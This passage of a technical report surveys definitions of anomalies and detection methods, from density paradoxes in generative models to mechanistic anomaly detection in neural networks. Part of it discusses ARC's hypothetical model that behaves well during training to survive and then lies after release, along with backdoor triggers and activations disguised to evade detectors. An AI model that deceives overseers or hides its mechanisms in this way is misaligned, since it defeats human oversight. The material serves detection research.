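Researchers took these objections more seriously after an experiment with deep generative models, which learn a distribution from examples and can produce new ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalising flow, on small grey images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They measured the likelihood (the density the model assigns) of new clothing images and of handwritten digits (MNIST). They repeated the experiment with colour photographs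 of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and of house numbers (SVHN).

The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ of the likelihood, divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

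The images of clothing and digits each have 784 pixels, so a gap of 1.125 bits per pixel adds up to 882 bits. The geometric mean likelihood of the digits is therefore about 2^882 times that of the clothing, even though the model was trained without any digits. A detector that flagged low likelihood would rate the digits as far more normal than the clothing.

Nalisnick and colleagues checked several possible causes. Histograms showed that a few extreme images were not responsible. Averaging five separately trained models gave nearly identical results, and the gap between the photographs and the house numbers was present throughout training. Other kinds of model also failed, including PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the previous ones, and variational autoencoders, which generate images from a compressed code. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to the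 photographs of animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

The result has an approximate explanation for a flow whose volume factor is constant. The pixels of the two colour collections have similar means, but the house numbers vary less, so they lie inside the distribution of the training images. A Gaussian with 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 2, shows the same effect without any error in the model. Its density, averaged geometrically, is almost 2 × 10^16 times as high for data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1 as for its own samples. Those data lie about 10 units from the centre, while the Gaussian's own samples lie about 20 units away.

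### Why the digits score so well

The variance calculation does not show what the models learned about images. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's likelihood under a model of clothing images and its share of zero-valued (black) pixels. Digits have large black backgrounds, which are easy to predict and dominate the total likelihood. Under a model of bacterial DNA, a sequence's likelihood also depended strongly on its share of the letters G and C.

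Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, showed the effect in a controlled experiment. They averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, enlarging the results to the original size, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and the compressed size of an image was stronger than −0.9, so ranking images by compressed size would have given nearly the same order as ranking them by likelihood.

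Some researchers blame the models for this. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the best-fitting bell curve peaks at 0, a value highly atypical of the data, just as the mean of the sixteen numbers lay in an empty gap. The paper argues that image models probably have similar errors. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) reports that the failure is less severe in newer flows built from more flexible networks, and attributes it mainly to optimisation. It also reports that an ordinary Gaussian with a full covariance matrix was highly competitive with the deep models.

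Model error must partly explain the digit result. No reasonable distribution of clothing photographs would produce a handwritten seven, so its true density should be close to zero. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that two image collections can be completely separate, because the slightest noise gives every possible image some density, but that density can still be extremely small. The digit experiment is therefore weak evidence for their view, which rests on the mathematics of changing scales.

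In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) use the difference between density and probability to explain how a model can assign digits such a high density yet never generate one. They consider a three-dimensional model that puts most of its probability on a thin sheet and a little on a distant thread. Suppose the sheet has a spread of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third, while the thread has a spread of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. If only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread, the density at its centre is still ten times the density at the sheet's centre, because the thread occupies so little volume.

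The effect can be very large when there are many dimensions. If digits occupy a region ten times thinner than clothing in each of 100 directions, a model could generate a digit only once in 10^50 samples and still assign digits about 10^50 times the density it assigns clothing. The effect runs only one way because it requires the unfamiliar data to be simpler than the training data.

The geometry shows how the failure is possible, but not why the excess density falls on digits. For that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on earlier studies by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Schirrmeister and colleagues, which found that flows mainly model fine local detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels. Digits share enough of these with clothing to get a high likelihood. The explanations are compatible, since the models learn the wrong regularities and the geometry allows this with almost no loss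 of sample quality.

### What the repairs assume

Ren and colleagues correct for the background by comparing two models. They train one on the original data and the other, the background model, on copies with some values replaced at random, typically 10% to 20%. The replacements destroy the objects but preserve general features such as the amount of black. The score is log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p is the density under the first model and p₀ is the density under the background model. A low score suggests an anomaly.

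This assumes that an image separates into a background and an object that are independent of each other, and that both models capture the background equally well. Ren and colleagues also chose the settings using examples of unfamiliar data, different from those in the final test. They used images of letters for the clothing model and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA model, which they then tested on bacteria discovered later.

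Serrà and colleagues avoid training a second model by using a file compressor. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where both terms are in bits per dimension and L(x) is the compressed size of the image. Suppose a garment costs 3.0 bits under the model and 3.4 after compression, while a digit costs 1.8 and 1.5. The digit has the higher likelihood, but its score is 0.3 against −0.4 for the garment, so it looks more anomalous. A compressor implicitly assigns a probability of 2 to the power of minus the file size, which makes this a likelihood ratio too. It assumes that the compressor is a fair model of images in general.

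The table gives the AUC for some of their experiments. All the image models except the first were trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Correction | Likelihood alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing against digits, PixelCNN++ | background model | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| Against house numbers, PixelCNN++ | background model | 9.5% | 93.0% |
| Known against later-discovered bacteria | background model | 62.6% | 75.5% |
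| Against house numbers, Glow | compressor | 8.3% | 95.0% |
| Against CIFAR-100, Glow | compressor | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Against TinyImageNet, PixelCNN++ | compressor | 64.2% | 58.9% |

The corrections work best on the image pairs that made the problem famous, where the unfamiliar images are much simpler. They help less with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain varied photographs like those in CIFAR-10. Even the 73.6% may be too high, because Serrà and colleagues compared the new images with the model's own training images. New CIFAR-10 photographs, which should have scored 50%, scored 61.8% with the same model and compressor.

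Le Lan and Dinh consider density ratios more promising because they stay the same under any change of scale, but someone must still choose the background distribution. In Ren and colleagues' method, part of that choice is to replace individual pixels. Replacing whole patches would produce a different background model and might change which inputs count as anomalies.

The typicality test assumes instead that unfamiliar data have an unusual average likelihood, either too low or too high. It works best when the anomalies arrive together. With the Glow model of clothing, Nalisnick and colleagues flagged 14% of batches of two digits and all batches of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 2% in both cases. The test may suit a laboratory that receives a batch from one faulty scanner, but it is less suitable for a bank that has to judge payments one at a time.

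Larger batches do not help the typicality test when normal and anomalous data have matching likelihoods. A model of celebrity faces gave almost the same distribution of likelihoods to faces and to CIFAR photographs, so the test could not separate them at any useful false alarm rate. The same problem arose with a PixelCNN model of clothing, where the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 images of letters. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalises the test and reports good results on the earlier benchmarks. It concludes that the failures of plain likelihood do not necessarily mean the models are badly calibrated.

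Kamkari and colleagues use their geometric explanation to address the problem. Their detector accepts an image only if it has a high likelihood and the model's distribution around it extends in enough directions. They report that it matches or outperforms the best methods based on the same models. The number of directions is more stable than density, because a smooth one-to-one transformation can bend a sheet but cannot turn it into a thread. With real data, however, someone has to decide how thin a direction can be and still count, and that again depends on the scale.

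### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that likelihood is "not inherently flawed" and that the trouble comes from properties of image space. They calculate likelihoods on the features of a pretrained network instead of on pixels, using a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into data step by step. They report performance on a par with the best existing methods.

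This assumes that the pretrained network has kept the differences that matter and removed the rest. Le Lan and Dinh had already argued that even features with a clear meaning can be stretched to produce any ranking. Ding and colleagues show that density can work well on a suitable representation, which is compatible with that argument, but they do not show how to recognise such a representation without knowing something about the anomalies.

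Models that fit the normal data better do not always detect anomalies better, which suggests that poor density estimates are not the main problem. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows do at least as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better, especially when the unfamiliar images differ in meaning from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a Gaussian model of features got steadily better at detection as the researchers replaced its covariance matrix with a cruder one, even though its fit to the normal data got worse.

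The machine fault that moves the centre of the readings from 0 to 3 shows how this can happen. A perfect model of the normal readings ranks readings by their distance from 0 and has an AUC of 96.7%. A model centred far below 0 fits the normal readings badly, but it ranks readings from lowest to highest, which raises the AUC to 98.3%. This ranking works better because the fault happens to raise the readings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a similar example and concludes that generative models are "not a principled solution" to the problem.

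Researchers still propose repairs. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) uses entropy to address the failure of flows, and cites work on why the failure rarely appears in tabular data. This is reassuring for banks and clinics, but even in a table with one column, switching from dollars to their logarithms can change which values have low density. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes the usual repairs for reducing everything a model has learned to one or a few numbers. Its method uses a model that combines many simple distributions and keeps the likelihood at each stage of the combination, but like the typicality test, it evaluates batches rather than single data points.

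### The representation as part of the definition

Low density can still be a useful criterion despite this objection. Once an analyst has fixed the features and their scales, the least dense 5% is a definite set, and a detector can estimate it well or badly. But Le Lan and Dinh show that P+ and α do not determine that set by themselves. A complete definition must also specify the representation or, equivalently, the reference distribution that counts as uniform.

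Ruff and colleagues concede part of this. They call a meaningful representation crucial for complex data and leave open how to define anomalies in high-dimensional spaces. These remarks concern complex or high-dimensional data, but the example of X and X² shows the same problem with a single number and no estimation.

The review's formal definition depends on the choice of scale, because scale affects the volume of the normal region, yet the review treats the feature map as one of the choices in building a detector. Two banks could therefore agree on the customer, the period and α, follow the definition exactly, and still disagree about whether the $10 payment is anomalous. If thieves often test stolen cards with small purchases, the bank that uses logarithms has the better detector, but it can't explain why without knowing what thieves do.

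## Anomaly as the product of a different mechanism

The bank that uses logarithms can defend its choice only by pointing to what thieves do, which is a fact about where payments come from. Some statisticians include the origin of the data in their definition of an anomaly. Douglas Hawkins gave the best-known such definition in 1980, describing an outlier as an observation so far from the others that people suspect a different mechanism produced it.

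The case for this view is strongest in fraud detection, maintenance and computer security, where people decide how to respond based on what caused an observation. A bank refunds a stolen payment and replaces the card even if the amount is ordinary, but it does nothing about an unusual purchase, such as a refrigerator, that the cardholder made herself. An engineer replaces a cracked bearing even if its vibration is still within the usual range. A network's owner removes a worm even if its traffic is common.

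Defining anomalies by their cause also avoids the problem of scales. Whether a thief made the $10 payment doesn't depend on whether the bank records dollars or their logarithms.

The view fits less well where rare events do harm whatever their cause. The worst flood in a century may come from the same kind of weather as every other flood, but a dam engineer still has to plan for it. What counts as a different mechanism can also be unclear. If the shopper's son uses her card with her permission, a different person makes the payment, but the bank doesn't want an alarm. Counting the thief but not the son as a different mechanism requires knowing what the bank cares about, which brings back the 2009 survey's view.

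Hawkins's definition also requires both a different mechanism and grounds for suspicion, and an observation can meet one condition without the other. The refrigerator purchase looks suspicious but is legitimate. The careful thief's $100 payments come from a different mechanism, but they arouse no suspicion and so are not outliers in Hawkins's sense. A bank that wants to count them as anomalies has to define anomalies by mechanism alone, and then the data may not reveal them.

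### Dogs, rare cats and new breeds

Some writers use three different words for observations, depending on where the observations come from. Ruff and colleagues illustrate the distinction with cats. The table also includes payment examples, which this report adds for comparison.

| Term | Origin | Among cats | Among the shopper's payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | a distribution other than P+ | a dog | a thief's purchase |
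| Outlier | a rare part of P+ | a LaPerm, which is a rare breed | a refrigerator |
| Novelty | a new part of a P+ that changes over time | a new breed | her first purchases after moving to another city |

Analysts often want to study anomalies, remove outliers before using the data, and update their models to include novelties. Ruff and colleagues nevertheless call all three "anomalies" because essentially the same methods detect them.

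That is reasonable for a detector based only on P+, which can't distinguish the three. But the bank still has to decide whether to block the card, ignore the payment or update the shopper's profile. If it mistakes a thief's payments for a novelty and updates the profile, they contaminate its record of normal behaviour.

The distinctions between the three words are less clear than in the cat example. Ruff and colleagues note that people often regard outliers as measurement errors, but a faulty instrument is a different mechanism, so its readings should count as anomalies. Their example of an interesting anomaly is a patient who survives a disease for a very long time. The patient may have unusual biology or may just have been lucky, and doctors would have to investigate to find out which.

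### From a reading back to its mechanism

If the analyst knows how both mechanisms behave and how common each one is, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular reading is an anomaly. With a share η of anomalies,

P(anomaly | x) = ηp−(x) / [ηp−(x) + (1 − η)p+(x)].

In the earlier example, the machine's normal readings follow the standard Gaussian, and a fault moves their centre to 3. Suppose that 1% of all readings come from the fault. At a reading of 3, the normal density is 0.00443 and the fault's density is 0.399. Weighted by how often each occurs, these become 0.99 × 0.00443 = 0.00439 and 0.01 × 0.399 = 0.00399. The probability that the reading came from the fault is therefore 0.00399 / (0.00399 + 0.00439), or about 48%.

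| Reading | Density under P+ | Probability that the fault produced it |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | about 1 in 72 million |
| 2 | 0.054 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 48% |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 95% |

The readings −3 and 3 are equally improbable under P+, so the 2021 review's definition classifies them the same way. But for someone looking for this fault, only 3 deserves attention, because −3 almost certainly has a normal cause.

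A reading of 3 is about as likely to be normal as faulty. Faulty readings have a much higher density at 3, but normal readings are 99 times as common, which nearly cancels the difference. If only one reading in a thousand came from the fault, the probability of a fault at 3 would fall to about 8%. A common mistake is to consider only how rarely normal readings reach 3 or more, about once in 740 times, and conclude that a reading of 3 is almost certainly a fault.

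Many errors remain even when both mechanisms are known perfectly. The rule that makes the fewest errors is to raise an alarm whenever a fault is more likely than not, which here means at readings above about 3.03. In a million readings, this rule catches about 4,900 of the 10,000 faulty ones and raises about 1,200 false alarms. It misses the other 5,100 because the two curves overlap.

If the two mechanisms produce the same distribution, p−(x) and p+(x) cancel, and the probability of a fault is 1% at every reading. No detector that uses only the reading can then do better than chance.

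Usually nobody knows P− or η, which can also make a reading impossible to interpret. The mechanism view states more exactly what a bank or an engineer wants to know, but finding that out takes information that P+ does not contain.

### What other measurements can add

Some of that information may come from other measurements of the same event. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) uses such measurements to separate two causes of an odd value. In a measurement anomaly, the true value is normal but recorded incorrectly, while in a mechanistic anomaly, the process that produces the true value has changed.

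A faulty measurement can be distinguished from a real change by looking at the variables that the measured value affects. For example, in a plant where temperature determines pressure and pressure determines flow, the pressure gauge might read far too low for the temperature. If the gauge is broken, the flow stays normal for that temperature. If a leak has really lowered the pressure, the flow falls too. A leak could also leave the flow normal if the effect of pressure on flow changed at the same time, but Suhr and colleagues prefer explanations that need fewer failures.

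This reasoning requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and assumes no hidden cause affects several of them. It also fails if nothing else in the data depends on the pressure. In that case, a broken gauge and a real drop in pressure give identical data when both produce the same range of odd values. Suhr and colleagues add that even the best possible classifier may mistake a very unlikely but normal value for the result of a changed process.

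A bank can use other measurements in the same way. The careful thief's $100 payments look like the shopper's, but the goods may go to an address she has never used.

### The usual reasons inside a neural network

Anyone with access to a neural network can record every intermediate number it calculates, which provides an unusually large number of other measurements. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in November 2022 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, proposes using this access to check whether a network produced an output for the usual reasons. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means finding information that a model has computed internally but that its output does not include.

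Its main example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a robber will tamper with the cameras. The two predicted pictures can be identical, so checking the output can't show which reason applies. ARC hopes to find out why the model usually predicts an undisturbed diamond, and then test whether the same explanation holds in a new case.

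The number f(x) describes the model's behaviour on an input x, such as its estimate of how likely the diamond is to appear safe. Over a set of normal cases, f varies around an average E[f]. For a new input x*, ARC wants to know how much of f(x*) − E[f] the usual reasons explain. An ordinary detector flags strange inputs, whereas this one would flag strange processing. These can occur separately, since a model may process an ordinary input abnormally or a strange input in its usual way.

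ARC admitted that it did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", but it sketched how a detector could use explanations even if the training cases included some unnoticed tampering. The analyst chooses a small ε, larger than the share of tampered training cases, and considers every set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the normal behaviour. The detector raises an alarm if any such set fails to explain the new case.

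For example, the diamond may appear safe because nobody tried to steal it (97% of cases), because a guard stopped a thief (2.5%), or because of tampering (0.5%). With ε = 1%, the analyst can leave out tampering, since the other two reasons cover 99.5% of cases, but not the guard. The detector therefore flags new tampering but not a guard stopping a thief. With ε = 3%, the analyst could also leave out the guard, and the detector would then flag a guard stopping a thief.

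ARC considers such false alarms manageable but sees a worse problem. If the training cases include no attempted robbery, a clever new defence against one is not among the usual reasons, and the detector may flag it just as it would flag tampering.

One possible remedy is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence works, both sensors give normal readings for the same reason, which is that the diamond is safe. A robber has to fake each reading separately. ARC had mostly postponed work on this idea until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

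### Alice and Bob

Researchers could test simpler versions without waiting for a definition. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) gave language models two known ways of answering. They trained the models further on twelve sets of questions so that a model answered correctly if the question contained the name Alice and followed a faulty rule if it contained the name Bob.

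In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 45 + 12 = 67. In another task, he says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. He is sometimes right by accident, because many cities are both north of the equator and east of Greenwich.

The experiment has three parts that later work kept:

- The trusted set contains examples of normal behaviour. Here it consists of Alice's easiest questions, because in practice people can check a model's answers only when the questions are easy enough.
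- The activations are the numbers that the network's layers calculate while it processes a question. Mallen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to predict Alice's answers, and used the classifiers' outputs as features.
- The score is the Mahalanobis distance of a new question's features from those of the trusted set.

They then tested whether the detector, which had seen no hard questions, scored those with Bob's name higher than those with Alice's. The best versions had an average AUC of 95%, and detection was almost perfect on most tasks where the models had really learned to treat the names differently. One version scored only 78% on a task about who wrote which books, where the models had not really learned to do so.

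These figures may overstate how well the detectors work, because every normal question contained the word "Alice" and a detector could succeed by checking for the name. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, therefore assigned sixteen names to each role. Its *mad research update* describes the new tests, in which the trusted set used four of Alice's names and the test questions used twelve others. Detection became harder on several tasks.

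Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report the fullest results, for the models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared online and offline detectors. An online detector learns from the trusted set alone and has to recognise the first anomaly it meets. An offline detector also gets the unlabelled test questions, so it can look for directions in which activations vary more on those questions than on the trusted set.

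They also tried features closer to the idea of a mechanism. These estimate how much the model's answer would change if one replaced part of its internal activity, for example with that part's average value. One other baseline checked whether rephrasing a question changed the answer, and another checked whether the activations resembled those for common misconceptions.

| Detector | Average AUC, Mistral | Average AUC, Llama |
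|---|---|---|
| Online: activations, local outlier factor | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Online: activations, Mahalanobis distance | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Online: estimated effects on the answer, local outlier factor | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Online: resemblance to misconceptions | 64.2% | not reported |
| Online: rephrasing | 50.6% | not reported |
| Offline: activations, excess variation | 93.6% | 79.1% |

The effect-based features gained almost nothing on Mistral and did slightly worse on Llama. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* likewise reports that none of the group's mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that used only activations. Trying many detectors didn't provide much independent evidence either, since the results of the two activation detectors in the table had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers.

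The detectors performed very differently across tasks, which the averages don't show. On arithmetic, the best detector for each model was close to perfect. On judging whether a review was positive, the average AUC over all detectors was 48.8% for Mistral and 52.8% for Llama, which is about chance. The best single result on that task was 76%.

Some of the failures can be explained by the experimental setup rather than the detectors. Llama never properly learned Bob's rule on three tasks, so there was little to detect. In the city population task, "true" was the right answer to all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones, which made her hard questions look unusual too. But Llama did learn to judge reviews differently for the two sets of names, and the detectors still had trouble with that task.

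In *mad research update 2*, EleutherAI calls the Llama results discouraging and says it is giving this work a lower priority. Johnston and colleagues also found that the detectors' success was related to the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, divided by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Calculating the ratio requires known examples of Bob's behaviour, so a user who has only a trusted set can't use it to check in advance whether a detector will work.

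A detector's success is also hard to interpret. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob gave the same answer (82.8%) as on those where they differed (79.0%). It may have detected that the model reached a correct answer by a faulty rule, which is what mechanistic anomaly detection should do. But training had led the model to sort the names into two groups, and the detector may have detected that sorting rather than the faulty rule.

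### Detection by attribution

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compare inputs without using activations because, they argue, an adversary can make activations look normal. Their method makes many small random changes to the network's weights and records how each change affects the network's performance on the trusted examples and its original answer to the new input. If the same parts of the network produce its answers in both cases, the changes should help or harm both together.

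Suppose three changes to the weights give losses of 1, 2 and 3 on a trusted example. A new input with losses of 2, 4 and 6 under the same changes has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example, which suggests a shared mechanism. An input with losses of 3, 1 and 3 has a correlation of 0. The score combines such correlations over the trusted set, and a low score suggests an anomaly.

Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker plants in a model and a particular trigger activates. Across seven attacks on image classifiers and four datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of defence, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUC was at least 98% for each type of backdoor, including in models with disguised activations.

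These results are much better than EleutherAI's, but they come from different tasks, so they don't show that the new method would have found Bob. Keenan and colleagues explain its success by arguing that a hidden mechanism must depend mostly on weights that hardly affect normal performance, because otherwise ordinary tests would probably reveal it. That is plausible for a backdoor, which is inactive until the trigger appears, but less clear for unwanted behaviour that uses the same parts of the network as normal behaviour.

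### Are "the usual reasons" better defined than "normal"?

In these experiments, the researchers built the second mechanism themselves, so they know which questions contain one of Bob's names and which images contain a trigger. This lets them count a detector's errors without deciding what is normal. ARC recommended backdoors as a test for this reason, but noted that they are more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately cares about.

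Outside such experiments, the trusted set largely fills the role that P+ has in the 2021 review. Keenan and colleagues write that it "serves to define the 'normal' behavior". Whoever assembles the set chooses whether to include robberies that a guard prevented, and that choice determines whether a good defence raises an alarm. Restricting the set to answers that people can check is sensible, but it excludes the hard questions for which they most need help.

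Johnston and colleagues also assume that anomalous processing shows up as statistical outliers among the network's internal behaviours. This applies the low-probability definition to activations instead of inputs, and the result again depends on what the analyst takes as the reference. In one test on Llama, they passed activations through a normalising flow trained on the model before it learned about Alice and Bob. The average AUC was 58% when they scored the output by the density the flow was trained to produce, and 74% when they scored the same output by its distance from the trusted examples.

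A definition of "reason" might reduce this dependence, but there was still none when Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC. The interview's introduction describes a mathematical definition of mechanistic anomalies as a hope.

Such a definition would also have to specify how finely to distinguish reasons. ARC imagines a model that gives accurate predictions during training only because it needs to survive, and gives false ones after release to bring about a robot rebellion. The accurate and false predictions both serve its goal of producing as many paperclips as possible. If that goal counts as the reason for each prediction, the reason is the same before and after release, and the false predictions are not anomalies. ARC hopes to detect the more specific difference between reporting a belief and choosing a useful lie, but if reasons are described that specifically, many harmless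 answers might also have different reasons from one another.

One of ARC's test cases shows that a difference in mechanism can be harmless. Someone asks a model whether at least one of two statements is true, and the model may answer "yes" because it accepts the first or because it accepts the second. If it relied on the first in every trusted example, a sufficiently sensitive detector would flag an answer that relied on the second, even if that answer were correct.

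## What experiments show about detectors that serve many kinds of anomaly

Every definition so far requires choosing something in advance, such as a normal law, a scale or a set of trusted examples. These choices would matter less if one detector worked well on every kind of anomaly without anyone specifying the kind. Researchers have tested many detectors on many data sets to find out, and the results depend heavily on which anomalies they chose.

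### Nine detectors, damaged digits and faulty products

Ruff and colleagues compared nine detectors on two collections of images. MNIST-C adds fifteen kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, fog, stripes and rotation, to the MNIST digits. MVTec-AD contains factory photographs of fifteen products and materials, from carpets to toothbrushes. The researchers trained the detectors on clean digits and tested them on each kind of damage separately. For MVTec-AD, they trained a new model on each product or material.

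The table gives AUCs in per cent. The averages are unweighted means of the published figures. AGAN uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial images and another is trained to tell them from real ones.

| Detector | Average, 15 kinds of damage | Average, 15 products | Brightness changes | Screws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 80.6 | 62.3 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Smallest ellipsoid | 62.8 | 65.5 | 99.0 | 35.5 |
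| PCA | 77.7 | 76.3 | 100.0 | 67.9 |
| Kernel density estimation | 57.5 | 63.6 | 100.0 | 36.9 |
| SVDD | 74.0 | 68.7 | 100.0 | 8.6 |
| Kernel PCA | 72.1 | 73.8 | 100.0 | 46.7 |
| AGAN | 95.9 | 77.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Deep one-class | 69.2 | 87.9 | 13.7 | 86.9 |
| Autoencoder | 89.9 | 63.1 | 100.0 | 77.9 |

The deep one-class model ranks first on products but seventh on digits. The autoencoder ranks second on digits but second to last on products. Simple models sometimes win too. PCA ties with kernel PCA for first place on toothbrushes, and kernel density estimation ranks first on wood.

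An AUC below 50% means the detector usually ranks anomalies as more normal than normal observations. Given a random defective screw and a random defect-free one, SVDD gives the defect-free screw the higher anomaly score about 91% of the time. Its scores do separate the two groups, so reversing them would raise the AUC on screws from 8.6% to 91.4%. The same reversal would lower its AUC on toothbrushes from 96.1% to 3.9%, and only someone with labelled defects would know which products needed it.

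The deep one-class model has the same problem with brightness. It usually maps digits with altered brightness closer to its centre than clean ones, while seven of the other eight detectors separate the two groups perfectly.

The product results give more support to the idea of a general method. The deep one-class model has the highest AUC on nine of the fifteen products. An analyst who knew the best of the nine detectors for each product would average 91.9%, only four points more than by using the deep one-class model throughout. However, the deep one-class model scores 52.4% on metal grids, little better than guessing, while AGAN scores 91.7%.

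### The stain and the wood grain

Kernel density estimation scored 94.7% on images of wood, ahead of the deep one-class model's 91.6%. This surprised Ruff and colleagues, because the method compares raw pixels without learning features such as shapes or textures. A detector might find some of the defects, such as small holes and stains, without those features, but the researchers wanted to check whether the method was in fact finding the defects.

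They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that divides a neural network's output among its inputs. To apply it, they first rewrote the kernel density score as an equivalent network with two layers:

hⱼ = γ‖x − xⱼ‖² + log n

s(x) = −log Σ exp(−hⱼ)

The first layer measures the distance from the image x to each of the n training images, and the second takes a soft minimum of these distances, so that the nearest training images count most. The technique then traces the score back through those images to individual pixels. Since a squared distance is a sum of squared pixel differences, a pixel that differs by 0.6 contributes 0.36 and one that differs by 0.2 contributes 0.04.

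For a photograph of wood with a liquid stain, most of the score came from the vertical grain and very little from the stain. Other photographs of wood gave similar results. Ruff and colleagues concluded that grain and defects happened to occur together in the test set. They compared the detector to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its master's unintended reactions.

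To correct this, they changed the kernel, which amounted to blurring each image horizontally before comparing it with others. This weakened the vertical stripes but left the stains largely intact. The AUC fell to 87%, which they consider a more realistic estimate of how well the detector would work on other wood.

The correction only partly succeeded. The similarity between the detector's explanations and the defects people had marked rose from 0.34 to 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 87% also comes from the same collection of photographs, so it does not directly measure performance on new wood.

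The researchers could choose the blur only because they knew that the defect was the stain, not the grain. A timber merchant looking for boards with unusual grain might prefer the original detector. The blur therefore gave the detector information about what kind of anomaly to find, which a general detector is supposed to work without.

Detectors that score almost perfectly on one kind of anomaly can still differ widely on another. All nine detectors scored at least 99.9% on digits with inverted stripes, but the explanations for three of them differed. Kernel density estimation responded to the stripes and to parts of the digit, the deep one-class model mainly to vertical edges, and the autoencoder also to the corners of the image. A test on stripes alone would have given no reason to prefer any of them, but on digits of altered size, kernel density estimation scored 5.0%, the autoencoder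 40.4% and the deep one-class model 79.8%.

An AUC is an average over the anomalies in the test set, so it predicts performance on future anomalies only if they resemble those. But people often want a detector because they don't know what future anomalies will look like.

### Where test anomalies come from

According to Ruff and colleagues, researchers build benchmarks, or shared test sets, in three main ways. One way is to label one class of an existing dataset normal and the others anomalous, as in the Deep SAD experiments. This takes little effort, but when the anomalies are ordinary photographs of other objects, a detector that finds them all may still miss a blurred or scratched image.

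Researchers can also create artificial anomalies by corrupting normal data, as in MNIST-C. This lets them control the type and number of anomalies, which helps them measure errors precisely, but they may not know what real anomalies look like or how to imitate them. Ruff and colleagues think the ideal is real data in which an expert has labelled the anomalies and perhaps marked the pixels responsible.

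Expert labels still depend on what the expert is looking for, as the two ways of labelling the thyroid records showed, and the same is true of factory photographs. MVTec, the software company that published MVTec-AD, has a separate collection of 3,644 images, MVTec LOCO AD. Some show scratches, dents or contamination. Others show "logical" anomalies, where a permitted object is in the wrong place or a required one is missing. A detector that inspects small patches for damage could do well on the scratches, dents and contamination but miss the logical anomalies, because every part visible in those images may be flawless.

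### What the large comparisons of tables found

One way to test detectors on many kinds of anomaly is to use more data sets. In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) ran 98,436 experiments with 30 algorithms on 57 data sets, mostly tables from fields such as medicine and finance. Of the 14 algorithms that used no labels, none was statistically better than the others, and Deep SVDD did worse than several shallow methods.

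When the researchers labelled just 1% of the anomalies in the training data, most semi-supervised methods (in the 2021 review's sense) outperformed the best unsupervised method. Most fully supervised methods needed labels for 10% of the anomalies to do the same.

Han and colleagues then generated four types of anomaly from models of the normal data:

- Local anomalies come from the same clusters as normal records but with five times the variance.
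- Global anomalies are uniform over a range slightly wider than the data.
- Dependency anomalies have features that are unrelated to each other, although in normal records they are related.
- Clustered anomalies form groups far from the normal ones.

LOF, which compares each record with its neighbourhood, was the best unsupervised method for local anomalies, and distance to the *k*th nearest neighbour was best for global ones. LOF came second on dependency anomalies but did badly on clustered ones.

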